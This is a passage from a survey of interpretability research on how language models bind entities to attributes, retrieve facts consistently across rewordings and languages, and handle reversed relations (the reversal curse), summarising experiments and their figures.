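An order of mention is easy to use with two people and harder with twenty. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested lists of up to 20 groups and found that models combine three ways of retrieving the answer. For the text "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea" and the question of what Tim loves, they work as follows:

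- Positional retrieval finds that Tim is in the fourth group and takes the drink or food from that group.
- Lexical retrieval looks for the item that goes with "Tim".
- Reflexive retrieval uses a pointer to the answer itself, here "tea".

A transformer needs something like reflexive retrieval to answer "Who loves tea?" Tokens can't attend to later tokens, so the state at "Tim" can't contain anything about the tea mentioned after it. But the state at "tea" can store a pointer to "Tim". When "tea" appears again in the question, the model can use this pointer to retrieve the name.

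In an ordinary prompt, all three mechanisms lead to the same answer. To separate them, Gur-Arieh and colleagues took the final token's hidden state from a second prompt: "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?" They patched it into the run on the original prompt just before the model retrieves the answer. The new answer shows what the state carried:

| Information that controls the answer | Answer on the original prompt |
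|---|---|
| Position: the second group | jam |
| Word: whatever goes with Ann | ale |
| Pointer: the item "pie" | pie |
| Nothing from the patch | tea |

The answer "pie" doesn't show whether the patch carried over a pointer or the answer itself. To test this, the researchers changed the second prompt so that its answer was "cod", a word that doesn't appear in the original prompt. After the same patch, the model didn't answer "cod", as expected if the state held a pointer, since the original prompt contained no "cod" to point to. When they patched one layer later, the model did answer "cod", so by then the state held the answer itself.

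In Gemma 2 2B, with a list of 20 groups, position almost completely controlled the answer at the start and end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers. Many of the others came from neighbouring groups, so the model may represent position only roughly there. Position's influence in the middle weakened as the list grew from 3 to 20 groups, which explains why earlier experiments with two or three pairs found such a clear effect of position.

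In the middle, the model relies mainly on the other two mechanisms. It relies more on reflexive retrieval when the answer comes first in its group, and mostly on lexical retrieval when the answer comes last. The pattern was similar in nine Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

To describe the mixture, Gur-Arieh and colleagues gave each group i a score:

score(i) = positional weight × bell curve centred on the positional group, + lexical weight if i is the lexical group, + reflexive weight if i is the reflexive group

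The bell curve is wider in the middle of the list, where the model tracks position less precisely. The weights were fitted to patched runs of Gemma 2 2B on sentences such as "John performed rock music on the piano", and the predicted probabilities were then compared with the model's own. A similarity of 1 means the two sets are identical.

| Version | Answer is the person | Answer is the genre | Answer is the instrument |
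|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without lexical | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without reflexive | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Without positional | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Exact position only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Same probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

A rule that always chooses the exact position does slightly worse than one that spreads the probability evenly, because it is completely confident even when it is wrong. Each set of probabilities is an average over 150 patched runs, which removes much of the variation between prompts, so the score of 0.95 doesn't mean that the formula predicts 95% of individual answers.

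The researchers also inserted filler sentences between the groups. As the text grew to about 10,000 tokens, lexical retrieval weakened and positional information became less precise, especially in the first half of the list. They suggest this could help explain why models often miss information in the middle of long texts.

### Looking back at a story

These experiments show which information controls the answer, but not the steps between the question and the answer. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traced these steps in stories about what characters believe. In one type of story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither can see what the other does. The model should answer "coffee" when asked what Carla believes the cup contains, and "unknown" when asked what Bob believes it contains.

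The steps rely on a pattern that Prakash and colleagues call a lookback. The model makes two copies of a piece of reference information. One copy, called the address, is stored at an earlier token alongside some useful content, called the payload. The other copy, called the pointer, is stored at a later token. An attention head at the later token compares the pointer with the addresses at earlier tokens and retrieves the payload stored with the matching address.

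For the question about Carla and the cup, the model uses two lookbacks:

1. The state at "coffee" holds an address made up of the ordering IDs of Carla and the cup, both second. Its payload is the ordering ID of the drink, which is also second. The question supplies matching pointers for Carla and the cup, so the final token receives the drink's ordering ID.
2. The final token uses this ordering ID as a new pointer, finds the second drink, and retrieves the word "coffee".

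If this is right, the final token's state should encode the drink's place in the story (its ordering ID) before it encodes the word. To test this, the researchers replaced that state with the final token's state from a second story, where the answer was "tea", the first drink mentioned. The model should then output "tea" if the patched state encodes the word, or "beer", the first drink in the original story, if it encodes the ordering ID. "Beer" is the wrong answer to both stories' questions. In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, patching between layers 34 and 52 produced "beer", and patching after layer 56 produced "tea".

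The model uses a third lookback when the story adds that Bob can see Carla's actions. The sentence about visibility gets its own ID, which later tokens use to retrieve information about Carla. Between layers 24 and 31, patching both the visibility sentence and the later tokens had an effect, but patching either one alone did not, as we would expect if the address and the pointer have to match. The payload may be the ordering ID of the observed character, but stories with only two characters can't confirm this.

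The experiments used 80 stories for which the model answered correctly, and the ordering IDs had to distinguish only two characters. Positional retrieval weakens in long lists, so a model would probably need more than these lookbacks to handle a story with twenty characters.

Other evidence suggests that models go back to the source of a link when they need it. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), an object has one colour in reality and another in a painting. At the object's token in a Qwen and a Pythia model, its own colours were only slightly easier to read out than those of a second object, and this advantage disappeared after about 16 filler sentences. A link can change, for example when someone moves an object to another box. In *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, Oh and Demberg (2026) identified a small set of attention heads in Gemma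 and Llama models that pass on the updated link and use it for questions about the entity.

### Adding the relation

A person can have a birthplace and a current home, so an ID for the person alone doesn't determine which city answers a question. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, extended ordering IDs to two dimensions. In "Sean, who hails from Phoenix, currently resides in Perm. Jose was born in Austin and is now living in Berlin", the relation of birthplace comes first and current home second. The four cities then have these coordinates:

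| | Birthplace (1) | Current home (2) |
|---|---|---|
| Sean (1) | Phoenix | Perm |
| Jose (2) | Austin | Berlin |

The researchers fitted a linear regression that predicts both coordinates from the hidden state at each city. At layer 15 of Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B, two to five dimensions were enough for a nearly perfect fit, and the states formed an approximate grid when plotted along the two main directions.

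To test whether the model uses the grid, they asked questions that don't name the relation, such as "like Sean to Perm, Jose to?" The model can find the answer, Berlin, by taking the relation's coordinate from "Perm" and the person's from "Jose". Moving the state at the example city, "Perm", to the next relation's coordinate lowered the score of the original answer and raised the score of the city in Jose's cell for that relation. Disturbing the states within the grid's dimensions reduced accuracy substantially, while disturbances of the same size in random dimensions had little effect.

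The relation's coordinate only indicates which of the things mentioned about Jose is relevant, and the answer comes from the text, whereas the matrix in an LRE produces the answer from stored information about the subject. The coordinate is more than a number in a sequence. In texts where a character works in one job, serves in another, hates a third and dislikes a fourth, the jobs that went with similar relations had similar coordinates.

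The texts were synthetic, and some came from another language model. In a set of real documents, the researchers found the grid only where the text resembled their training examples.

### How many links a model can hold

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, measured how recall declines as a prompt lists more pairs of entities and tasks. After the list, they added distracting text and then asked for one entity's task. They defined a model's capacity as the number of pairs at which recall has fallen to halfway between its level with a single pair and chance.

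In 11 models with up to 3 billion parameters, capacity grew roughly as the number of parameters to the power of 0.82, so doubling a model's size raised its capacity by about three quarters. A coarser test on larger models showed that greater size alone doesn't guarantee greater capacity. In Pythia models, recall fell past the halfway point between 3 and 6 pairs at every size from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. In Qwen2.5 models, this point rose from 3 pairs at 0.5 billion parameters to at least 24 at 3 billion, then fell to 16 at 7 billion. Newer training methods may explain the difference between the families, but the comparison doesn't isolate their effect.

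Two links can also interfere with each other when a model must form both at one token. Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, gave models the text "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks", then asked for one of the four links, such as what Bob prepares. "Food" is the first token at which the model can combine both people with the object. Qwen3-32B did barely better than chance, and even much larger open models often made mistakes. Nearly all the models did almost perfectly when each link had its own sentence. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro mostly succeeded on the original version, but how they do it is unknown.

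A token can hold information about more than one entity. In Qwen3-32B, a probe could read a character's trait from the tokens describing that character and, along a different set of directions, from the tokens describing the next character. Given "Alice is tall. Bob is cool", the states for Bob's sentence also encode that the previous character is tall. Patching experiments showed that the model uses this second copy to work out who came after Alice. It doesn't use the copy to answer who is tall, since patching it had no effect on that answer.

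### What makes binding emerge in training

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch and tested whether they developed abstract representations that work for any token. They found that the variety of the training data matters more than the transformer's design, although attention seems well suited to matching tags such as binding IDs.

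In the main task, the networks had to infer a pattern from one example and apply it. After "dog cat cat", the correct continuation of "sun moon" is "moon", because the example has the pattern ABB. After "dog cat dog", the correct continuation is "sun". The networks used arbitrary tokens, so the words gave no clue.

For each pattern, Li and Webb averaged the hidden states at the example's last token. They then subtracted one pattern's average from the state in a new prompt and added the other's. If the network represents the pattern separately from the tokens, its answer should switch. When the networks first reached 95% accuracy, the share of answers that switched was 0% for those trained on 50 different tokens, 5% for 100 tokens, and close to 100% for 500 or more. With 100 tokens, training on ten patterns instead of two raised that share to 95%.

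The networks with small vocabularies therefore solved the task at first without representing the pattern abstractly, probably by relying on statistics of particular tokens. Their flip rates rose sharply too, but only with much longer training.

Li and Webb also trained networks on a binding task with sequences like "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the answer is "tall". They exchanged the average states for questions about the first and second entity. This flipped the answer 23% of the time with a vocabulary of five tokens and close to 100% of the time with larger ones. The rate fell to 44% when each token could serve only as an entity or only as an attribute during training. This restriction can't prevent binding IDs from emerging when the data is varied in other ways, because pretrained models form them even though names in ordinary text are nearly always entities.

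A network made only of MLP layers also reached a flip rate of 100% on the binding task, so this kind of tag doesn't require attention. The transformer did learn the pattern task about twice as fast. But the binding task is much simpler than ordinary text. Its two pairs always occupied the same positions, so the tag may only have indicated which position to copy from. Feng and Steinhardt ruled out that explanation for LLaMA by moving the states, but Li and Webb report no such test for their networks.

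## Does a model give the same fact when the question is reworded?

The LRE for capital-of comes from a prompt with fixed wording, but people can ask for a capital in many ways. If the model stores the relation once and every wording leads to it, the answer shouldn't depend on the wording. If the answer changes, some wordings may not lead to the stored fact, or the model may store the fact more than once, with different wordings leading to different copies. Earlier results don't settle which of these explanations is right. Wording had only a small effect on Valer and colleagues' linear probes, while the format of the examples changed function vectors a great deal.

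### Counting pairs that agree

Paraphrase consistency is the share of pairs of wordings that get the same answer. With n wordings, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Suppose a model completes four sentences about a television series:

| Wording | Answer |
|---|---|
| Seinfeld premiered on | NBC |
| Seinfeld originally aired on | NBC |
| Seinfeld was first shown on | NBC |
| Seinfeld made its debut on | ABC |

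Four wordings make six pairs. The three sentences completed with "NBC" form three pairs that agree, and the fourth sentence disagrees with each of them, so consistency is 3/6, or 50%. One odd answer lowers consistency less when there are more wordings. With nine wordings, 28 of the 36 pairs would still agree, or 78%.

A model can be consistent and wrong. If it answered "ABC" all four times, its consistency would be 100%. A model that always gave a relation's most common answer would also score 100%. So researchers often also report a stricter score, the share of facts that the model gets right with every wording.

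### ParaRel and its successors

In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) built the ParaRel benchmark, which has 328 sentence templates for 38 relations. They used it to test BERT and similar models, which fill in a blank anywhere in a sentence. The models could choose only among the relation's possible answers, which makes it easier for their answers to agree across rewordings.

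The most consistent model, BERT-large, reached 61.1% consistency. It got 48.1% of facts right with the standard wording but only 29.5% with every wording. Consistency varied by relation, from 92% for capital-of to 44% for owned-by. Some of the disagreement probably came from guessing, since consistency was 65% for facts that at least one wording retrieved and 48% for the rest. But consistency was just 79% even when two templates shared their key words and grammatical structure and differed only in details such as tense or word order.

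To make the answers more consistent, Elazar and colleagues continued training the smaller BERT-base with a penalty for disagreement between wordings. If two wordings produce probability distributions P and Q over the possible answers, the penalty is the sum of the KL divergences in both directions, KL(P‖Q) + KL(Q‖P). They trained on three relations and tested on 25 others.

| Version of BERT-base | Consistency | Accuracy, standard wording | Right with every wording |
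|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.2% | 45.6% | 27.3% |
| Ordinary training on the templates | 60.9% | 46.9% | 30.9% |
| Ordinary training plus penalty | 64.0% | 47.4% | 33.2% |
| Penalty only | 80.8% | 16.9% | 9.1% |

The improvement carried over to new relations, although ordinary training on the templates accounts for almost half of it. Consistency is a poor target by itself, as the last row shows. The model trained with only the penalty learned to answer consistently but lost most of its correct answers.

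Hagström, Saynova and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency...*, removed duplicates and conflicting entries from ParaRel, such as those listing both Sony and Nintendo as the producer of the SNES-CD. On the cleaned version, consistency rose only from 67% in LLaMA 7B to 71% in LLaMA 65B. Atlas, a model that looks up Wikipedia passages before answering, reached 74% with just 330 million parameters. Without the passages, its consistency fell to 60%.

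Some of the measured inconsistency comes from the test itself. Hagström and colleagues found that awkward templates, such as "died at Edinburgh", and overlapping answers, such as "Glasgow" and "Scotland" for a birthplace, affected the scores. Some templates also aren't true paraphrases. *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) points out that ParaRel expresses a person's religion as "is a follower of", which only partly fits the relation.

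Yang, He and colleagues (2024) introduced a larger successor, ParaTrex, in *UniArk*, with 1,526 templates for 40 relations. They attribute inconsistency partly to some wordings being much more common than others in the training text, so the model learns to predict answers well after those wordings and less well after the others.

Consistency was lower still outside English. Fierro and Søgaard (2022), in *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models*, translated ParaRel into 45 other languages and compared wordings within each language. Two multilingual models, mBERT and XLM-R, averaged 43% consistency. In Japanese, mBERT's consistency was 52%, partly because it kept predicting the same common word, but only 15% of its answers were right. In simplified Chinese, adding a full stop to the sentence lowered consistency from 51% to 46%.

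### Stable averages and unstable answers

In more recent models, rewording barely changes overall accuracy but still changes many individual answers. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 32B. They generated paraphrases with a language model, filtered them for equivalent meaning, and had people check a sample. The models gave free-form answers with random sampling turned off, and a grader marked each factual answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

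On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, GPT-4.1 got 38.3% right with the original wording. Scoring each question by its most common grade across all wordings gave 38.4%. Yet 29.7% of questions received more than one grade, and for 13.9% the grade for the original wording differed from the most common one. These differences barely changed overall accuracy because the gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

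These figures can't be compared directly with ParaRel's. Two different wrong answers get the same grade, which hides some inconsistency, but one differing grade among many wordings is enough to count a question as unstable. *RoParQ* (2025) uses another measure, based on how much accuracy varies across three wordings. Faghih and colleagues found that larger models in the Qwen3 family were more consistent and that reasoning before answering helped, but neither eliminated inconsistency.

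Models often got a question right with at least one wording, which Faghih and colleagues take as a sign that the models know the answer but retrieve it unreliably. But more wordings also give a model more chances to guess correctly. Faghih and colleagues also had models reword each SimpleQA question before answering, and six of the seven tested gave more correct answers. For GPT-3.5, correct answers rose from 9% to 12%, but incorrect ones rose from 40% to 68%, so the model was mostly attempting more questions. GPT-4.1 provides better evidence that rewording helps, as its correct answers rose from 39.4% to 41.8% with almost no increase in errors.

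Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to distinguish facts that a model lacks from facts that it fails to retrieve. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it after reading the passage that leads up to it. They counted a fact as known only if the model also answered four questions correctly. Two questions asked for the object in different wordings, and the other two asked for the subject in different wordings.

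GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95 to 98% of the facts, but they failed to recall about a quarter to a third of all the facts when they answered without reasoning first. When models trained to reason did so before answering, they recovered 40 to 65% of the encoded facts they had missed. Rare facts were the hardest to retrieve. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited, but it directly recalled 63% of the encoded rare facts, compared with 85% of the popular ones.

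A model also fails the test if it can't answer in reverse, so this gap isn't a measure of inconsistency between wordings. Calderon and colleagues compared questions that closely followed Wikipedia's text with more natural rewordings and found no significant difference in any of 104 statistical tests. That is compatible with the SimpleQA results, because changes to individual answers can cancel out in overall scores.

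Wording matters much more when the prompt contradicts what the model has learned. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) tested 31 models on such prompts and found that rewording the question alone could change the rate of memorised answers by up to 95 percentage points. A model's preference between the memorised answer and the one in the prompt became readable with the logit lens mainly in the late layers.

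### The same fact in another language

Translation is a more extreme kind of rewording, since the names change too. In *Lost in Multilinguality*, Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) took 2,619 facts available in 17 languages and tested Llama 2 7B and the smaller BLOOM-560M on them in the languages each model supports. They measured consistency between two languages as the overlap between the facts the model got right in each. Consistency was lower for languages with non-Latin scripts, such as Arabic, Chinese and Korean.

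They then compared hidden states for questions in different languages. Until about layer 12 of Llama 2, the states were similar whenever the questions asked for the same relation, even about different countries. After that, they stayed similar only if the questions asked for the same fact. Agarwal found the same order in English, with the relation before the subject. The similarity ended around layer 28 of 32, when the model switched to the language of the answer.

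Many errors arose when the model switched to the language of the answer. When the question about Canada's capital was in Chinese, the logit lens showed "Ottawa" in English in the middle layers, but the model answered with the Chinese name for Toronto. On average, the right answer ranked above the model's eventual wrong answer until the final layers.

Wang and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing the last layers with an affine map, computed in much the same way as an LRE. They used one map per language for all relations, starting from layer 30 in Llama 2. Average accuracy rose from 71.5% to 76.1% in Llama 2 and from 43.2% to 51.7% in BLOOM, and consistency between languages rose too. A single map can't store thousands of separate facts, so the model must have retrieved the additional correct answers before the replaced layers.

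Some failures happen earlier, when the model fails to match an entity's names in two languages. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) finds that the model's answers in the two languages rarely agree when this happens. Ai, Ihsani and Kan (2025), in *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?*, report that consistency depends on language family and script, and that training on text that mixes languages is among the most promising ways to improve it.

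A model can also fail to transfer a fact to a second language at all. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) started with a model trained on English and continued its training on Persian text. In the strictest version, they removed every Persian sentence that named the subject of any of 500 test facts. The model then had to choose the right answer in Persian from five similar options, such as the capital and other large cities of the same country. It failed on a large majority of the facts it had learned in English.

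This experiment controls the training data directly, which studies of finished models can't do. But the model has only 572 million parameters, and removing the sentences also removed the subject's Persian name. The model may therefore have learned the fact in English but had no way to connect it to the Persian question.

### Different neurons for different wordings

The strongest evidence for separate stores within one language comes from Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*. For each wording of a ParaRel fact, they looked for "knowledge neurons", the MLP neurons that seem to contribute most to the answer. They then measured how far the wordings shared neurons:

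overlap = neurons found for at least two wordings / neurons found for any wording

If one wording gives neurons a, b and c, and another gives c, d and e, the overlap is 1/5.

In Llama 3 8B, 77% of facts fell below the overlap threshold under all three methods of finding the neurons. These low-scoring facts had an average overlap of about 0.03. Even the high-scoring facts averaged less than 0.2, so the two groups differ in degree.

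Chen and colleagues also set the neurons for one wording to zero. For low-overlap facts, this erased the answer to that wording in 34% of cases but the answers to other wordings in only 4%. For high-overlap facts, the figures were 28% and 30%. Zeroing the neurons for all the wordings of a low-overlap fact erased more answers, but it also seriously damaged the model's general ability to predict text.

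In a further test, researchers weakened the strongest attention scores for one wording of a question. This lowered the activity of the neurons identified for that wording but hardly affected those identified for other wordings. They conclude that attention selects which neurons supply the answer.

These results show that the model processes different wordings differently, but it may still store the fact only once. Some of the neurons may help the model recognise the question rather than retrieve the answer. Erasing the neurons also failed about two thirds of the time even for the wording used to find them, so the method seems to miss much of what the model uses. *One Mind, Many Tongues* (2024) warns that locating neurons from a single wording can give inaccurate results and argues for using several wordings in several languages.

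Studies of tasks other than factual recall find more overlap when they trace circuits, the connections between components that produce an answer. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared circuits for rating sentences before and after rewording the instruction. On one task in Qwen2.5-7B, the circuits shared 75% of their connections, at least as many as circuits traced from two halves of the same data did. In *Query Circuits* (2025), circuits for differently worded versions of a name-tracking question had about 500 connections each and shared 66. Both results suggest that rewording often leaves part of the mechanism unchanged.

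### One store or several?

In GPT-style models, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so "Seinfeld premiered on" and "Seinfeld originally aired on" can both use the same information that the early layers retrieve at "Seinfeld". If the answers differ, the cause must be how the model processes the later tokens. This argument doesn't apply when the subject comes at the end of the question, or to BERT, which attends in both directions.

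Training experiments also show that a model can recall one stored fact from many wordings. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) made up 100 facts for each of five relations and trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to memorise them with a meaningless token in place of the relation, as in "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross". They then trained it briefly on half of the facts using one ordinary wording, such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?"

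Accuracy on wordings the model had never seen rose from 36% to 76%. The model could also retrieve the other half of the facts, which it had seen only with the meaningless token. In a test on who wrote various made-up books, training on one fact in one wording was enough for 76% accuracy on new wordings. The model also answered well in German, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese, and questions about unrelated relations didn't trigger the memorised answers. One example couldn't have made so many other facts available if every wording needed its own copy of a fact.

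This shows what a model can do with facts it has memorised in a single form. Ordinary training text repeats a fact in many forms, so a model could still store it more than once. The second sets of layers that Hochman and colleagues found for most facts suggest that models keep some backup copies, but they don't show that a model keeps a separate copy for each wording.

Within one language, the evidence favours the view that different wordings of a question largely rely on the same stored fact, but that models don't always retrieve it. The experiments of Wu and colleagues support this most directly, and it is consistent with the finding that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro often fail to recall facts they encode. The neuron results of Chen and colleagues are the main evidence against it. The evidence across languages is more mixed, because Llama 2 often retrieves the right answer but then fails to translate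 it, while the small English-Persian model mostly failed to transfer facts between the languages.

Activation patching could test the two explanations on individual facts. A researcher would take a failing wording with the subject at the end and replace the subject's hidden state with the one from a wording that works. If the answer became correct, the failing wording had kept the model from retrieving the fact at the subject. If the answer stayed wrong, the problem would more likely be in how later tokens use that state.

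## Do stored relations support inverses, chains and negation?

A knowledge graph that holds the triple (Tom Cruise, mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer) can be searched by subject or object, so it can answer both who Cruise's mother is and who Pfeiffer's son is. It can also join this triple to any other that mentions Pfeiffer, for example to find the birthplace of Cruise's mother. A language model, however, may recall a fact only in the direction its training text stated it, and it often fails to combine two facts unless it writes out the steps.

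### Facts that work in one direction

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, such as that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time". One set of 30 facts always put the name before the description, and another set of 30 always put the description first. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings. A third set gave its facts in both orders, to show the model that such sentences can be turned round. The test questions used new wordings. These are the results for the largest model, with 175 billion parameters:

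| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% is partly due to the scoring, since a long description is harder to match exactly than a name. In reverse order, models given a description assigned the correct name no more probability than a random name from the training data. This held in all 12 fine-tuning runs across four model sizes.

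When the prompt included the fact and three worked examples, GPT-3 made the same reversal for 97 to 100% of the facts at every size, even with only 350 million parameters. So the model can reverse a fact that it reads in the prompt, but it can't recall the name from the description using its weights alone.

Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities. It named the parent 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 child-parent pairs. When given the parent's name from one of these pairs, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time, even though one correct answer in ten tries counted as a success. Because GPT-4 had supplied all the pairs, the 33% should be compared with 100% rather than 79%. This result is less conclusive than the one with invented names, because the researchers didn't know how often each order appeared in the training data. GPT-4's later training may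 also have made it less likely to identify private people, but the original Llama models, which had no such training, showed a similar gap.

Some relations have no usable inverse. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping A and B in a sentence isn't always a valid reversal, so a fair test has to define the inverse for each relation. Thousands of people play the trumpet, for example, so asking who plays it doesn't identify Miles Davis. The invented descriptions avoid this problem because each fits only one person. Inverting an LRE doesn't give the model a usable inverse either, since researchers do that calculation outside the model to edit a hidden state.

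### Is the problem the relation, the order or the names?

Training a model on a sentence that names Tom Cruise and then his mother makes her name more likely after his. Berglund and colleagues suggest that the update does this by changing what the model retrieves when it processes "Tom Cruise". The update need not make the model retrieve Cruise when it processes his mother's name.

A model might also fail because it hasn't learned that "son" is the inverse of "father". Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, separated this possibility from the effect of order. They trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on made-up families. For the test families, the text contained only statements like "A is the father of B", which allow three kinds of question:

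| Question | Answer | Order of the names | Relation word |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is the father of who? | B | As in training | Same |
| Who is the son of A? | B | As in training | Inverse |
| Who is the father of B? | A | Reversed | Same |

At the best settings, the models answered more than 95% of questions about the son correctly, although the training text never called B anyone's son. Accuracy on the reversed question about the father peaked at about 50%, even though that question uses the same word as the training text. The gap was similar for symmetric relations such as friend, which have no inverse word to learn. It almost disappeared for people's jobs, which the text stated in both orders. It also disappeared in a diffusion model, which fills in hidden words in any order instead of writing from left to right. So in these small models, the obstacle is mainly the order of the names. Zhu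 and colleagues did not test reversal in pretrained models.

Order could matter because a model represents an entity differently when it reads the name and when it predicts the name. In *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, Wang and Sun (2025) argue that transformers fail to bind these two roles together. This kind of binding concerns long-term knowledge, unlike the tags that link entities and attributes within a prompt. Wang and Sun first gave every entity a single embedding instead of a name made of tokens. They trained transformers on some facts in both directions and others in only one, then tested the missing direction. The transformers reached a mean reciprocal rank of 0.81 to 0.975. This score averages 1 divided by the rank of the right answer, so always ranking it first scores 1 and always ranking it second scores 0.5. With two-token names, accuracy was 0.0%.

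Overlapping names cause a second problem, because learning about one entity also changes the representations of others. Let α and β be the activity of an MLP layer's neurons for two names. Let g_a and g_b be the changes that training calls for in the two entities' vectors. One training step of size η then changes the first vector by

η·[(α·α)·g_a + (α·β)·g_b]

If α is (1, 1, 0) and β is (0, 1, 1), then α·α is 2 and α·β is 1. The first entity's vector therefore also receives the change meant for the second entity's, at half the weight of its own change.

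To connect the two roles, Wang and Sun trained a model to predict the internal representation of the object instead of the tokens of its name. This made reversal possible, although it worked less well in deeper models and when more entities shared a token. Adding a layer that keeps entities separate improved the results further but didn't help a standard transformer. These results support their explanation, but the design requires researchers to know in advance where the model forms its representation of an entity.

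### One reversible fact or two one-way facts?

Other remedies train the model to predict in both directions. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on text in the usual order and in reverse, keeping names intact. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which learns by filling in blanks, reached about 80% accuracy on a reversal task, compared with 0% for Llama.

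In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) investigated what two training methods change inside a model. One hid random words and had the model predict them from the words on both sides, as BERT does. The other gave a left-to-right model each sentence with blanks, followed by the full sentence, so that it could learn to fill in the blanks. Models given ordinary next-word training scored close to 0% on the reversed questions.

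| Test facts | Words hidden, read from both sides | Copy with blanks, read left to right | Either method, if A is never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial symbols | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons of nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

On the two sets with English sentences, the first method used BERT-Large and the second used Gemma 3 4B, so the difference between the methods may come from the models. The last column is more informative. If a fact links A to B, the reversed question gives B and asks for A. The models failed completely at this unless training sometimes hid A and made them predict it from B. The successful methods therefore train the reverse lookup, but on sentences that keep the original order.

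Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the MLP activity that predicts B from A with the activity that predicts A from B. The two were far apart, and by one method they were about as far apart as the activity for unrelated facts. A linear probe also found no consistent direction that leads from a fact to its reverse. The researchers conclude that the model stores a fact and its reverse as separate entries. This evidence is only suggestive, because the two patterns of activity have to produce different names and would differ somewhat even if the model stored the fact once. The linear probe also doesn't rule out a nonlinear link between them.

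### Teaching the inverse without stating it

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* that a model can learn the reverse direction of a relation from sentences that add no facts. These sentences, which they call an identity bridge, link each entity to itself, as in "The name of Alice is Alice."

A simplified version of their proof shows why this could help. Suppose that Alice's husband is Bob, and that a matrix turns the person in the question into scores for the two possible answers:

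| | Question about Alice | Question about Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Score for Alice | p | x |
| Score for Bob | 1 | q |

Training on the husband fact sets the lower-left entry to 1. To answer the reverse question, about Bob's wife, the model must have a positive x. Under the proof's assumptions, gradient descent favours the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm, which is the sum of its singular values. With the husband fact alone, the norm is smallest when p, q and x are all zero, so the model learns nothing about Bob's wife. The identity statements set p and q to 1. The norm is then about 2.24 if x is 0, but exactly 2 if x is 1, because the two columns become identical and the matrix has rank one. The matrix with the smallest norm that fits the training data therefore includes the reverse fact.

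Whether extra training examples help a model reverse a relation depends on their wording. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on 100 randomly matched couples. Adding statements like "the name of Alice is Alice" never produced correct reversals. Accuracy on reversed questions rose from zero to about 50% when they instead added a question about the wife of Alice's husband, with the answer "Alice", and several copies of the original fact. Many of the errors came from the model copying the name in the question, such as answering "Bob" when asked who Bob's wife is.

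Accuracy also fell as the names got longer, from nearly 100% for single-token numbers to about 50% for two-token names and 10% for three-token names. This fits Wang and Sun's finding that transformers can reverse facts about entities that have their own embeddings, but not about entities with multi-token names. The experiment shows that left-to-right models can learn a reverse fact that the training text never states, but so far only with carefully chosen sentences and short names.

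### Two facts in one pass

To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model needs the facts that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. The question doesn't name Texas, which is called the bridge entity. A model that answers immediately has to find Texas and use it within a single pass through its layers.

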